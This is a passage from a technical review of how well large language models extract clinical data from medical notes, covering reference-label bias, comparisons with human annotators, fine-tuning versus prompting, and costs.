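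Finding the 30 label errors is useful because anyone maintaining that database would want to correct them. The revised accuracy is less trustworthy, because the procedure can raise the score but can hardly lower it. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, the model is wrong on 100 and the reference on 80, including 40 that both get wrong.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
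|---|---|---|
| Model right | 860 | 40 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 |

The model and the human annotation agree on 900 of 1,000 answers, so the model's first score is 90%, which happens to equal its true accuracy. An expert then rechecks the 100 disagreements, judges all of them correctly, and finds the model right in 40. Its score rises to 94%. The 40 answers that both got wrong still count as correct, because the expert rechecked only the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, notes that experts typically advise against this procedure because its estimates are biased. A simple remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well.

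Showing annotators the model's answer first leads them to repeat some of its mistakes in the reference. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled text, some of them with suggestions from an LLM. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but people adopted them readily and felt more confident. For some labels, the models' F1 was as much as 0.56 higher when scored against the assisted labels than against unassisted ones. These were subjective tasks outside medicine, so the effect on a clinician copying a tumour size could be much smaller. It would probably matter more for judgements such as whether a symptom is "current".

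Even clinicians who only approve or reject a model's output need a common standard. When clinicians reviewed *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset that an LLM extracted from discharge summaries, one routinely marked an entry "Ambiguous" if the note gave no strength for a drug. Others marked such entries "Approved", though they all agreed that the model had captured everything in the text.

Some reference annotations come partly from software. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) assembled 10,011 planned medical actions and accepted many of them because three LLMs agreed. In an audit, human decisions matched these accepted answers 88.4% of the time. The researchers sensibly scored models only on the human-reviewed part.

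In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) built their reference with a rule-based program that filled in 14 fields for each of 2,923 CT reports on blood clots in the lungs. They accepted the program's answer wherever it fitted the reporting template, and two radiologists reviewed the 769 entries that didn't fit. One of the tested systems kept the same accepted answers and sent only the failures to an LLM. About 98% of its scored entries therefore matched the reference automatically, which accounts for most of its 99.8% accuracy. The LLMs recovered a median of about 88% of the entries that the rules had failed to read. The reference itself seems sound, because a random audit of 400 accepted entries found no mistakes by the program.

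### What "human-level" can mean

Comparing a model with a human consensus doesn't show whether the model is as good as a person, because no individual person is scored against that consensus. An accuracy of 90% would be excellent for a field on which doctors agree 85% of the time, but poor if they agree 99% of the time.

A better design scores the model and a person against the same reference. In the counts reported by Hier and colleagues, GPT-5.2 differed from the reference on 105 of the 1,700 decisions, the student on 93 and the neurologist on 72, so the model was close to the student. But the student and the neurologist had also made the reference, so any answer they agreed on was automatically scored as correct, which gave them an advantage over GPT-5.2. Reviewers later judged that 45 of the model's 83 apparent false positives were probably valid findings that the two people had missed.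 The researchers left the scores unchanged, which was reasonable because they had not reviewed the model's 22 false negatives or the answers on which everyone agreed.

Ideally, the people compared with a model should have no part in making the reference. Fink and colleagues came close to this by having eight radiologists label the reports separately. The radiologists had a pooled F1 of 0.92, while the best LLMs reached 0.98. But both had an accuracy of 99.5%, so the gap in F1 comes from a small number of entries. Flatiron Health, which compiles cancer data from medical records, gets its human benchmark by having two abstractors work on the same charts.

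To claim that a model is no worse than a person, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, as a German radiology trial did. They decide in advance how much worse the model may be, then check whether the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger shortfall. Suppose people are right 92% of the time, the model is right 91% of the time, and the margin is 3 percentage points. With 200 separate answers from each, the 95% interval runs from 6.5 points worse to 4.5 points better. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the model could be worse by more than twice the margin. With 2,000 answers from each, the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 0.7 points better, so the model passes.

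A poor reference makes this test easier to pass. If 7.5% of the reference answers to a yes-or-no question are wrong at random, a true gap of 3.5 points appears as about 3. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes leaving out one annotator at a time and testing whether the model matches the remaining annotators as well as the omitted annotator does. This method doesn't need a single agreed reference.

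### Different patients for the model and the doctors

In all of these designs, the model and the people read the same notes. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead compared two separate groups of breast cancer records from five Korean hospitals, 3,100 records in total.

| | Manual review | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,366 | 1,734 |
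| Source | Full hospital record | De-identified extract from a data warehouse |
| Items collected per record | 89 | 31 |
| Physician hours | About 1,025 | About 96 |
| Accuracy in 50 checked records | 100%, against the full record | 90.8%, against the extract |
| Deaths recorded | 11 (0.8%) | 41 (2.4%) |

The study shows that two physicians with an LLM can process a large set of records quickly. The time saved per item is smaller than the 91% reduction in hours, because the manual reviewers collected nearly three times as many items per record. They spent roughly 30 seconds per item, compared with about 6 seconds for the LLM group.

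The accuracy figures are harder to compare because each group was checked against a different source. Four of the study's authors checked 18 items in each of 50 records per group, or 900 answers per group. If the warehouse extract lacked a fact, the model could be marked correct for leaving it blank. Even if the 900 answers were independent, the confidence interval for the model's 90.8% would run from about 89% to 93%, so the study doesn't establish that accuracy exceeds the researchers' 90% threshold. The perfect manual score is also surprising, given how often other studies find human mistakes.

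Kang and colleagues suggest that the model found more deaths because tired reviewers overlook information scattered through a record. That is possible, but nobody verified the additional deaths, and the researchers say they could be extraction errors. The two groups also had different patients, data sources and follow-up dates. Differences between the data sources might explain the additional deaths. More advanced cancer in the model's group doesn't seem to, since stage III disease was more common in the manual group (12.0% against 8.3%).

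The problem with the design is especially clear in the intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between two sets of numbers and were near zero even for age (0.013). If both methods had processed the same patients, the ages would have matched almost perfectly. Pairing unrelated people would likely produce values near zero, so these values are not evidence about either method.

The most informative result on accuracy is that the model combined the information correctly for only 53% of the 260 patients in its group who had several operations. Comparing the model with doctors would require giving both the same records, which the researchers recommend for future work.

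### Do labels need reasons?

A model's output may also differ from the reference because the model follows a different convention. Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, tested five LLMs on the 100 test notes in CLIP. They argue that when labels have no recorded reasons, it is impossible to tell whether a model failed at clinical reasoning or followed a different convention, and that the scores may therefore underestimate the models.

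A fine-tuned BERT model was better than GPT-5.2 at finding sentences that call for action, with an F1 of 0.866 against 0.813 on the measure available for both. It was also better at assigning CLIP's seven categories of action, with a macro F1 of 0.668 against 0.570. They report that GPT-5.2 beat BERT at finding these sentences, with a macro F1 of 0.895 against 0.668, but GPT-5.2's figure averages over two classes (action or no action) and BERT's averages over the seven categories.

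Annotation conventions could explain part of that gap, since BERT learned them from 518 annotated notes and the LLMs did not. But Dalmia and colleagues support their argument with only a few examples. They don't count the errors due to conventions, and no clinician rechecked the labels.

The examples are also easier to resolve than Dalmia and colleagues suggest. In one discharge list, annotators had labelled two antibiotics as medication actions but not aspirin or several other drugs. This follows the published guidelines, which include new drugs with an end date and exclude simple additions to the list. Dalmia and colleagues' definition of the category covers instructions to "start, stop, change, hold, or adjust medications" but doesn't mention end dates, so some of the mismatch may come from their own instructions to the models.

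In another example, an instruction to stop taking Lasix, a diuretic, had only the patient-instruction label. Dalmia and colleagues attribute this to the rule that labels sentences by their section heading. But that rule adds a label, and CLIP allows a sentence to have several, so it looks more like an annotator left out the medication label. Recording a reason for the automatic label would have helped little, since the reason would only have been the heading.

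In a third example, a sentence said that doctors had started warfarin, a blood thinner, with a target range for a blood test. The models often missed that somebody would have to keep monitoring the patient. Dalmia and colleagues classify this as a difficulty with implied actions, so here they could identify a model failure without any recorded reason.

"Impossible" is therefore too strong, because guidelines can settle some cases and a new review by clinicians can settle others, as it did for 43 of the 48 disagreements in the study by Holmes and colleagues. Annotators' reasons would still help where a rule leaves room for judgement. For example, one labelled sentence in CLIP describes a change of antibiotics during the hospital stay. The annotator may have applied the end-date rule, because the patient went home on two of the drugs, or may have made a mistake, and a short note could have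 shown which.

Another option is to use more detailed labels. Apartsin and Aperstein note that CLIP records only a stretch of text and a broad category, and they add separate fields for the type of action, its timing, any condition attached to it and how firmly the clinician requested it. When given the relevant text, five LLMs identified the type correctly 85% to 91% of the time, but got all four fields with fixed options right only 18% to 35% of the time. Detailed labels make disagreements easier to locate, but they also require more decisions from annotators, which creates more chances to disagree.

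An easier way to test whether the model and the annotators followed different conventions is to put the full annotation guidelines in the prompt and run the model again. Errors that disappear were probably due to conventions. A clinician can then review the remaining errors, along with a random sample of the answers that matched the annotation.

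## Does fine-tuning beat prompting?

Fine-tuning gives a model many worked examples of a project's annotation conventions, while prompting relies on a written description and perhaps a few examples. For span-level extraction, the best fine-tuned models have beaten prompted ones, usually by a wide margin, and prompted models from the GPT-5 generation still scored lower. Prompting has a better chance at field-level extraction, where the question can state most of the convention.

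### Fine-tuned LLaMA and fine-tuned BERT

Hu and colleagues (2024 preprint, published in a journal in March 2026) compared the two kinds of model that people usually fine-tune for this work. They did not test prompting, so their results can help readers choose which model to fine-tune but can't show whether fine-tuning is necessary.

Of their 1,588 notes, 1,342 came from UT Physicians, a group of clinics in Texas. The rest were 146 sample reports from the website MTSamples, 50 notes from the intensive care database MIMIC-III, and 50 from the 2010 i2b2 competition. They used the i2b2 notes only for testing and trained on 1,413 notes from the other three sources. The table gives F1 with exact matching.

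| Test notes | Entities: BERT | Entities: LLaMA-3-8B | Entities: LLaMA-3-70B | Relations: BERT | Relations: LLaMA-3-8B | Relations: LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.898 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| MTSamples | 0.833 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.670 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.855 | 0.808 | 0.859 | 0.858 |
| i2b2 (not used in training) | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.703 | 0.739 | 0.744 |

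In extracting entities, BERT trails LLaMA by only about one point (0.01 of F1) on notes from UT Physicians, which supplied 1,292 of the training notes, but by more than seven points on the i2b2 notes. The i2b2 notes are probably more like the training notes than they seem, because some come from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the hospital that also supplied MIMIC-III. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA gives most of the benefit of the 70-billion-parameter version and is much cheaper to run.

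The LLaMA models do better than BERT at extracting relations because they propose fewer false links. On the i2b2 notes, BERT found more of the true links than LLaMA-3-70B (recall 0.766 against 0.727), but a larger share of the links it proposed were false (precision 0.649 against 0.761). If people are going to check every link, BERT's output could be more useful.

In the error analysis, the 70B models missed fewer entities than the smaller LLaMA models but produced slightly more false positives. BERT made more errors of both kinds. Hu and colleagues also report that BERT made fewer boundary errors, which is hard to reconcile with their scores. BERT's score drops more than LLaMA-3-70B's on all four test sets when matching changes from relaxed to exact, for example by 9.8 points against 6.0 on i2b2. The error analysis may have classified partial matches differently.

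In a manual check of 40 sentences from each source, the annotation error rate was 7.5%. The models had found entities that the annotators missed, so their true precision is probably somewhat higher than the published figure. With that many annotation errors, I would not choose between models based on a one-point gap.

### The same models with and without training

*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compares prompting and fine-tuning on notes from two of the same sources. On MIMIC-III notes, Llama-3.1-8B's exact F1 for entities was 0.345 with prompting alone and 0.850 after fine-tuning. For relations, the score rose from 0.203 to 0.860.

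GPT-4o was the best prompted model on the MTSamples reports, with an F1 of 0.602 under exact matching and 0.834 under relaxed matching. Hu and colleagues' BERT scored 0.833 and 0.910, respectively, on reports from the same source. If the test reports are comparable, GPT-4o trailed by 23 points under exact matching and 8 under relaxed matching, so most of the exact-matching gap came from where it started and ended the extracted text.

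In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) set a much harder task. They used published Japanese case reports on rare diseases, which annotators had marked with 113 categories. Some categories also record whether a finding is present and whether it concerns the patient or somebody else. The 433 test sentences contain 15,119 marked items, about 35 per sentence. They prompted nine open LLMs with instructions and a list of 109 category labels, but no worked examples.

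| Model | Relaxed F1, prompted | Relaxed F1, fine-tuned | Exact F1, prompted | Exact F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.337 | 0.908 | 0.218 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.273 | 0.914 | 0.159 | 0.880 |
| LLM-jp-3.1-13B | 0.038 | 0.882 | 0.013 | 0.840 |
| LLM-jp-3.1-1.8B | 0.017 | 0.833 | 0.001 | 0.780 |
| UTH-BERT | – | 0.836 | – | 0.764 |
| NICT-BERT | – | 0.841 | – | 0.803 |

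With prompting alone, all nine LLMs scored far below both BERT models, and the best of them, MedGemma, reached 0.337. After fine-tuning on 1,672 sentences, the eight LLMs with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models. Fine-tuning improved the choice of items, their labels and their boundaries. MedGemma's exact F1 was about two-thirds of its relaxed F1 before fine-tuning and 96% of it afterwards.

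Badly formatted output doesn't explain the prompted models' low scores. Han and colleagues also ran these models with software that allowed only valid output and permitted labels. Relaxed F1 changed by no more than 0.014 for seven of the nine models. The score for LLM-jp-4-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from 0.150 to zero because the constraint also applied to the reasoning.

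The length limit on the output mattered far more. An LLM has to write out every item it finds, and the software cuts off the output at a set number of tokens (word pieces). With a limit of 900 tokens, the eight larger fine-tuned LLMs scored between 0.817 and 0.830, below both BERT models. The output hit that limit for about a fifth of the sentences, which contained about half of all the items. The fine-tuned scores in the table come from limits of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens.

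Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PVminerLLM*, found a similar gap in 1,137 messages and survey answers, mostly from patients but with some replies from clinicians. The task was to label things like money worries or requests for approval. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 51% on the 26 detailed labels. Fine-tuning raised it to 81%. A fine-tuned model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 72%, well above the prompted 70B model. Patients write quite differently from doctors, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on clinical notes.

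### How newer commercial models compare

Most of the models above are small or old. *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language* (De Almeida, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a held-out fifth of a public set of 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes, with 12 entity categories. GPT-5 had a micro F1 of 0.66 with minimal reasoning and 0.69 with medium reasoning. The researchers abandoned the run with high reasoning because it was too slow and expensive. The best BERT-type model, mmBERT, reached 0.76 after fine-tuning on a desktop computer. GPT-5 with medium reasoning still beat five of the nine BERT-type models.

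The study's design probably favoured the fine-tuned models. For each one, the researchers used the probability threshold that gave the highest F1, apparently on the test notes. They also divided the notes so that rare categories appeared in both the training and test sets. With an ordinary random division, mmBERT averaged 0.69, the same as GPT-5 with medium reasoning, although the two scores come from different test notes.

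GPT-5 also received little guidance, since its prompt contained only the category names and one worked example. Even extensive medical knowledge might not be enough to infer that "Concepts & Ideas" includes durations such as "2 dias" (two days), or that "Phenomena" includes a blood glucose reading.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 find terms in discharge summaries and give each a SNOMED CT code. The scores depended heavily on how the model had to report each term's location. When Opus 4.6 had to give the start and end character positions, its F1 was 2.6%. When it could quote the term and say which occurrence it meant, and ordinary software worked out the positions, its F1 was 61.2%. The same change raised GPT-5.2's F1 from 16.3% to 55.4%.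 LLMs are bad at counting characters, so a low score for locating terms may partly reflect a poor choice of output format.

KIRI, an open dictionary-based system that the researchers retrained on the same annotation scheme, had an F1 of 77.6%. The comparison needs some caution because the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product that supplied many of the test labels. They acknowledge that this favours their own system, which scored 89.9%. KIRI probably benefited too because, unlike the LLMs, it had been trained on labels made in the same way.

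GPT-5.2 also trailed a fine-tuned BERT model on the discharge notes in CLIP, as the previous section described. So the evidence suggests that fine-tuned models outperform prompted commercial models as well as prompted open ones, though the gap is smaller for commercial models and the prompts often lacked detail. A fairer test would give a current model the full annotation guidelines and a good set of examples.

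Better prompts help. When Fodeh and colleagues replaced a minimal prompt with one that defined the labels and gave rules for telling them apart, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 on the detailed labels rose from 27% to 44% without worked examples. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), which uses a local scheme with 19 categories, most of the improvement also came from adding descriptions and examples. The best model in that study, Qwen2.5-14B, reached a micro F1 of 0.78. I therefore expect the true gap between fine-tuning and prompting to be smaller than the published comparisons suggest, but not to disappear.

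### Why exact spans are hard to prompt for

An annotation scheme contains many small decisions that medical knowledge can't settle. In Hu and colleagues' instructions, the drug in "Ortho Micronor 0.35 MG" is "Ortho Micronor", without the strength. In "probable left paravertebral dilated vascular structure", the problem entity is everything after "probable", including the location, but the body location entity is only "paravertebral", without "left".

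A model fine-tuned on thousands of examples learns the annotators' habits without anyone having to write them down. A prompted model uses its own default boundaries, and exact matching counts each mismatch as both a false positive and a false negative. Even the fine-tuned models in *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made boundary errors most often, such as marking "severe headache" where the annotators had marked "headache".

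Field-level extraction removes most of this difficulty. Suppose a note mentions a patient's atrial fibrillation four times. A system marks two mentions exactly, marks one as "chronic atrial fibrillation" where the annotators left out "chronic", and misses the fourth. Exact matching gives it two true positives, one false positive and two misses, for an F1 of 0.57. If the system only has to report whether the patient has atrial fibrillation, it gets the answer right.

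Fields also depend on conventions, but these can often be stated in a sentence or two, as with ConText's 14-day rule for historical conditions. This is probably why GPT-4 Turbo could find nearly all the care facility stays in the Johns Hopkins notes with only a prompt. Repetition doesn't always prevent errors in a field, though. If the system attributes the mother's breast cancer to the patient just once, it may get the patient's diagnosis field wrong even if it handles everything else well.

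### How many annotated notes does fine-tuning need?

Fine-tuning can need fewer notes than the 1,413 in Hu and colleagues' training set if they come from the same source as the notes the model will be used on. In a supplementary experiment, they trained models on only the set's 25 MIMIC-III notes and tested them on other notes from that source. BERT had an exact F1 of 0.818 for entities and LLaMA had 0.819, though the published table is inconsistent about which LLaMA model this was. When trained on all 1,413 notes, BERT scored 0.810 on the same test, so the other 1,388 notes did not improve its entity extraction. They did improve its relation extraction, from 0.754 to 0.808.

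The 25 notes were long hospital notes in which annotators had marked 6,124 problems, tests, drugs and treatments, about 245 per note. A model would learn much less from 25 short clinic letters. It makes more sense to count annotated items than notes, and to count them for each category, since a model will probably do badly on a category with ten examples however large the total is.

A model may need fewer local examples if it has already been fine-tuned on similar tasks. Peng and colleagues tested this with four annotated datasets, one on drugs and their side effects, two on social circumstances and one on chest X-ray reports. They fine-tuned LLMs on three datasets at a time, with written instructions for each task, and tested them on the fourth. The table gives average exact F1 for their best model, GatorTronLlama, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra pre-training on clinical text.

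| Training on the held-out dataset | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no practice on the other three | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| None, after practice on the other three | 0.360 | 0.315 |
| 5 examples | 0.735 | 0.682 |
| 10 examples | 0.757 | 0.712 |
| 20 examples | 0.781 | 0.769 |

The model was trained on these examples rather than being given them in a prompt. The jump from 0.360 to 0.735 with only five examples suggests that it could already do much of the task and mainly lacked the local conventions. The same model averaged 0.90 for both entities and relations on these four datasets when trained on each one in full. With about 20% of the training data, the practised models came within 0.005 of full training. The datasets range from 505 to 1,877 notes, so 20% is at most about 100 to 375 notes. Two of the datasets cover social circumstances, which probably made the held-out test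 easier for those two.

Peng and colleagues also compared model types after full training on each dataset separately. GatorTronLlama averaged 0.898 for entities and BERT-large averaged 0.874, a modest difference, like the one Hu and colleagues found. The gap was larger for relations (0.898 against 0.833), and most of it came from two datasets. But a BERT-type model with 9 billion parameters reached 0.895 for entities when the researchers phrased the task as questions, so size and the form of training seem to explain part of the LLMs' advantage.

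Fine-tuning data can also come from outside hospitals. In *Pub2FedIE*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained some of the models on public datasets, mostly from biomedical papers. They then reused Hu and colleagues' annotations to simulate three institutions that train a shared model without exchanging notes. Each institution trains its own copy of a small LoRA correction, and a central server averages the three copies.

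With 240 local training examples per institution, training on the practice set raised average entity F1 by 14.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 18.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B. With 3,840 examples, the gains were only 0.8 and 1.1 points. The practice set had just 16 samples for each of 11 tasks, which the software repeated many times. The models probably learned what an extraction task looks like and how to write the answer, since so few samples seem unlikely to have taught them much medicine.

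### What fine-tuning costs, and when it pays

Annotation is usually the main expense of fine-tuning. Suppose an annotator takes an hour per note and costs $50 an hour, and renting a graphics processor (GPU) costs $3 an hour. Annotating 100 notes would cost $5,000, and annotating Hu and colleagues' full training set of 1,413 would cost about $71,000. Training on that full set took 38.6 GPU-hours (about $116) for LLaMA-3-8B and 273.5 GPU-hours (about $820) for LLaMA-3-70B. BERT took 96.8 GPU-hours, more than the smaller LLaMA, because it went through the notes many more times.

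Cao and colleagues' smallest training runs were even faster. On one GPU, training for all three simulated institutions took 11.4 minutes with Qwen3.5-9B and about 2 minutes with Llama-3.1-8B.

BERT's advantage is that it takes less time and memory to run. Hu and colleagues report that the LLaMA models were up to 28 times slower, which is roughly the ratio of total running times over all the test notes. LLaMA-3-70B ranged from 20 times slower on the UT Physicians notes to 51 times slower on MTSamples. It used 146 gigabytes of memory across two GPUs, compared with 73 for the 8B model and 66 for BERT, though these amounts depend heavily on how many notes the software handles at once.

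The next table scales the published timings, which are assumed to be elapsed times, up to a million notes. It uses de Almeida and colleagues' November 2025 prices for GPT-5. The notes differ in length and language, so only the large differences are informative.

| System | Seconds per note | Approximate cost per million notes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1.7 | $1,400 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | 8.9 | $7,400 |
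| LLaMA-3-70B, fine-tuned, two GPUs | 45 | $75,000 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18 | $9,600 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 116 | $84,000 |

Better software or hardware can change these figures a lot. Peng and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter LLM takes about 32 milliseconds per note, only about twice as long as a small BERT-type model, which takes about 15.

On these assumptions, spending $5,000 on annotation to train a BERT model would become cheaper than paying for GPT-5 after about 60,000 notes if GPT-5 uses medium reasoning, or about 610,000 if it uses minimal reasoning. A typical research study has far fewer notes, so cost alone would seldom justify fine-tuning. Accuracy is the better reason if the project needs exact spans or has many closely related categories. A large hospital that processes every new note could have both reasons to fine-tune.

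Fine-tuning also makes definitions harder to change. If a registry changes what counts as a recurrence, a prompt needs only a new sentence and a new test, while a fine-tuned model needs new training notes. For a short study with a few fields that are still changing, being able to revise definitions easily could matter more than several points of F1.

An LLM can also reduce the cost of training a small model by doing most of the annotation. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, from 2024, describes training a 110-million-parameter BERT model on labels from an LLM and a few human-annotated notes. With 50 human-annotated notes, the model came within 2.2% to 6.1% of a BERT model trained entirely on human annotation. The small model takes little compute to run, but it can reproduce the LLM's mistakes, so people still need to annotate the test notes.

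A sensible approach is to annotate those test notes first, then prompt a model with the full guidelines. If the result isn't good enough, the team can annotate training notes in batches of perhaps 25, retrain after each batch, and stop when the score on a separate development set no longer improves.

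## How accurate are prompted models on a single note or report?

Prompting works best when the answer is in a single document and the question has a few fixed options. The best prompted models are nearly as accurate as trained people at extracting facts stated outright in a note. They do worse when the answer requires judgement, such as whether a cancer is responding to treatment. Most published tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably do somewhat better.

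### A stated fact and a judgement from the same report

Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of question on the same documents. Their preregistered study used 400 German-language scan reports on cancer patients at the University Hospital Basel in Switzerland. They refined their prompts on 100 reports, then tested five open models on the other 300, using the hospital's own computers. Two people independently filled in every field, and a senior oncologist settled their disagreements. A model counted as non-inferior if its accuracy was less than 5 percentage points below the human coders'.

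| Field | Human accuracy | Accuracy of gpt-oss-120b | Agreement between the two coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis, organ by organ | 98.4% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Type of primary tumour | 95.2% | 94.0% | 91.5% |
| Response to treatment | 86.0% | 78.3% | 76.2% |

All five models passed the test on metastasis but failed the one on treatment response. The metastasis test was easy to pass because the correct answer was "absent" for 2,441 of the 2,634 organs. A program that always answered "absent" would have been 92.7% accurate, less than a point below the threshold. Llama 3.3 70B passed even though more than a third of the metastases it reported were false (a precision of 64.6%). The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had a precision of 90.6%, but its published scores imply that it missed about 49 of the 193 true metastases. That is a recall of roughly 75%, compared with about 91% for the human coders.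 Most errors concerned the lungs and lymph nodes, where radiologists often use vague wording.

The models reported progression too often when classifying treatment response. When the researchers reduced the options to progression or no progression, 22% to 30% of the models' "progression" answers were wrong, compared with 3% of the human ones. The models missed few true progressions. Treatment response is hard to classify partly because it is a change over time, and both people and models saw a single report without the earlier scans or treatment history.

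The human coders had an advantage because any answer they agreed on became the reference. Two findings suggest that this mattered. First, gpt-oss-120b agreed with each coder about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Second, two senior oncologists reviewed the 128 answers on which gpt-oss-120b and the reference differed, without knowing the source of either answer, and overturned the reference in 30. Against the corrected reference, the model was non-inferior on treatment response too. But the oncologists rechecked only disagreements, so the corrected result probably overstates the model's accuracy, and the true gap likely lies between the original and corrected results.

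### Yes-or-no questions about clinic notes

Clinic notes are usually longer and less orderly than scan reports. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the latest note for each of 100 patients at Stanford's clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The models answered ten yes-or-no questions about diagnosis, treatment and progression. Three specialists answered the same questions separately, then agreed on reference answers.

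The specialists' own answers were 96.2% accurate on average. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 97.5%, and seven of the 12 models did not differ significantly from the specialists. The published confidence interval for gpt-oss-120b, 97.3% to 97.7%, is too narrow because it comes from asking every question ten times. With only 1,000 distinct answers, a realistic interval extends at least one percentage point in each direction.

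Nearly every model was close to 100% accurate on whether the patient had sarcoidosis, a disease that doctors usually confirm by biopsy and then record plainly. Accuracy was generally between 80% and 90% on whether respiratory symptoms had worsened. Some notes described more coughing in the history but called the patient "clinically stable" in the assessment, often because the clinician had carried text forward from an earlier visit. The specialists also disagreed more on this question.

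In their multiple sclerosis study, Hier and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 17 features in each of 100 neurology notes. GPT-5.2 made about as many errors as the student annotator, but of a different kind. The table combines the results for all 17 features.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Pre-medical student | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
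| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, prompted | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| ClinPhen, a rule-based tool (73 notes) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT, fine-tuned on 80 notes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

GPT-5.2 missed fewer findings than either the student or the neurologist, but it recorded more that were not in the reference. For example, it recorded psychiatric symptoms in 29 notes, while the student recorded them in 15 and the neurologist in 13. The instructions defined overactive reflexes by the grades doctors write down, and GPT-5.2 had excellent agreement with the neurologist on these (kappa 0.90). The student recorded overactive reflexes in only one note and agreed with the neurologist no more often than expected by chance.

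Fine-tuning usually does best at span-level extraction, but it did badly here, probably because it had too few examples. The 100 notes contained fewer than 300 positive answers, spread over 17 features. ClinPhen relies on a dictionary of symptoms, so it can miss a walking problem that a note implies only by mentioning a cane.

### Why one study found much lower accuracy

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, November 2026) reported far lower scores. The researchers asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 notes, made up of 180 admission notes from the US National Institutes of Health and 200 discharge notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1, 72.5%. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, compared with 85% for answering "no" every time.

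Both this study and the Stanford one tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Their F1 was 93% in the Stanford study and between 70% and 73% in this one, so the use of old models doesn't explain the gap between the studies.

A more likely cause is how precisely each study defined its questions. At Stanford, the prompts contained detailed rules, and the specialists answered the same prompts to set the reference. Mukherjee and colleagues used one fixed prompt to ask whether the patient had the condition. It didn't specify, for example, whether a single low potassium result counts as "fluid and electrolyte disorders", or how to treat conditions that were only in the patient's past.

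The reference labels may also be part of the problem. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a radiology resident labelled the Boston notes, with a senior radiologist checking samples. The resident recorded peptic ulcer disease in 23.5% of the Boston notes, while the student recorded it in 4.4% of the NIH notes. The patients were different, but the annotators may also have applied different definitions. Because they never labelled the same notes, the effects of patients and definitions can't be separated.

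Scores varied widely between conditions. The Claude and GPT models averaged an F1 of about 93% for hypertension and about 77% for drug abuse, though the drug abuse figure is very uncertain because only nine notes recorded it.

### Why judgements are harder than stated facts

When a note states a fact, the model mainly has to find and copy it. Discharge summaries often list allergies and medications under their own headings, and in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* per-item accuracy was 99.8% for allergies and 97.2% for discharge medications. Accuracy was lowest, at 92.2%, for "pertinent results", where the model also has to decide which tests are pertinent.

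Many diagnoses are never written down. A note may give a body mass index of 37 without using the word "obesity". *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) paired discharge summaries with possible diagnoses and tested whether models could judge if the summary supported the diagnosis. On its 823 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did best, each with an F1 of 0.62. The researchers chose positive cases that two earlier models had both rejected, so these scores don't reflect typical accuracy. F1 is also a poor guide here, because answering "yes" to every pair would score 0.60. GPT-5, with an F1 of 0.56, judged 66% of the pairs correctly.

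In one case, the summary listed drugs that doctors commonly give to patients with kidney failure but didn't mention the condition. The experts counted the diagnosis as supported, but GPT-5 did not. Hier and colleagues instead used a prompt that allowed only what the note stated explicitly, so they counted it as an error when GPT-5.2 inferred spasticity from a prescription for baclofen, a muscle relaxant. Both conventions are reasonable, since inferred diagnoses might be useful in a study of undiagnosed disease but would not belong in a registry of confirmed ones. The prompt has to specify whether the model should make such inferences. When Yang and colleagues removed the request to consider implied evidence, GPT-5's recall fell from 50% to 24%.

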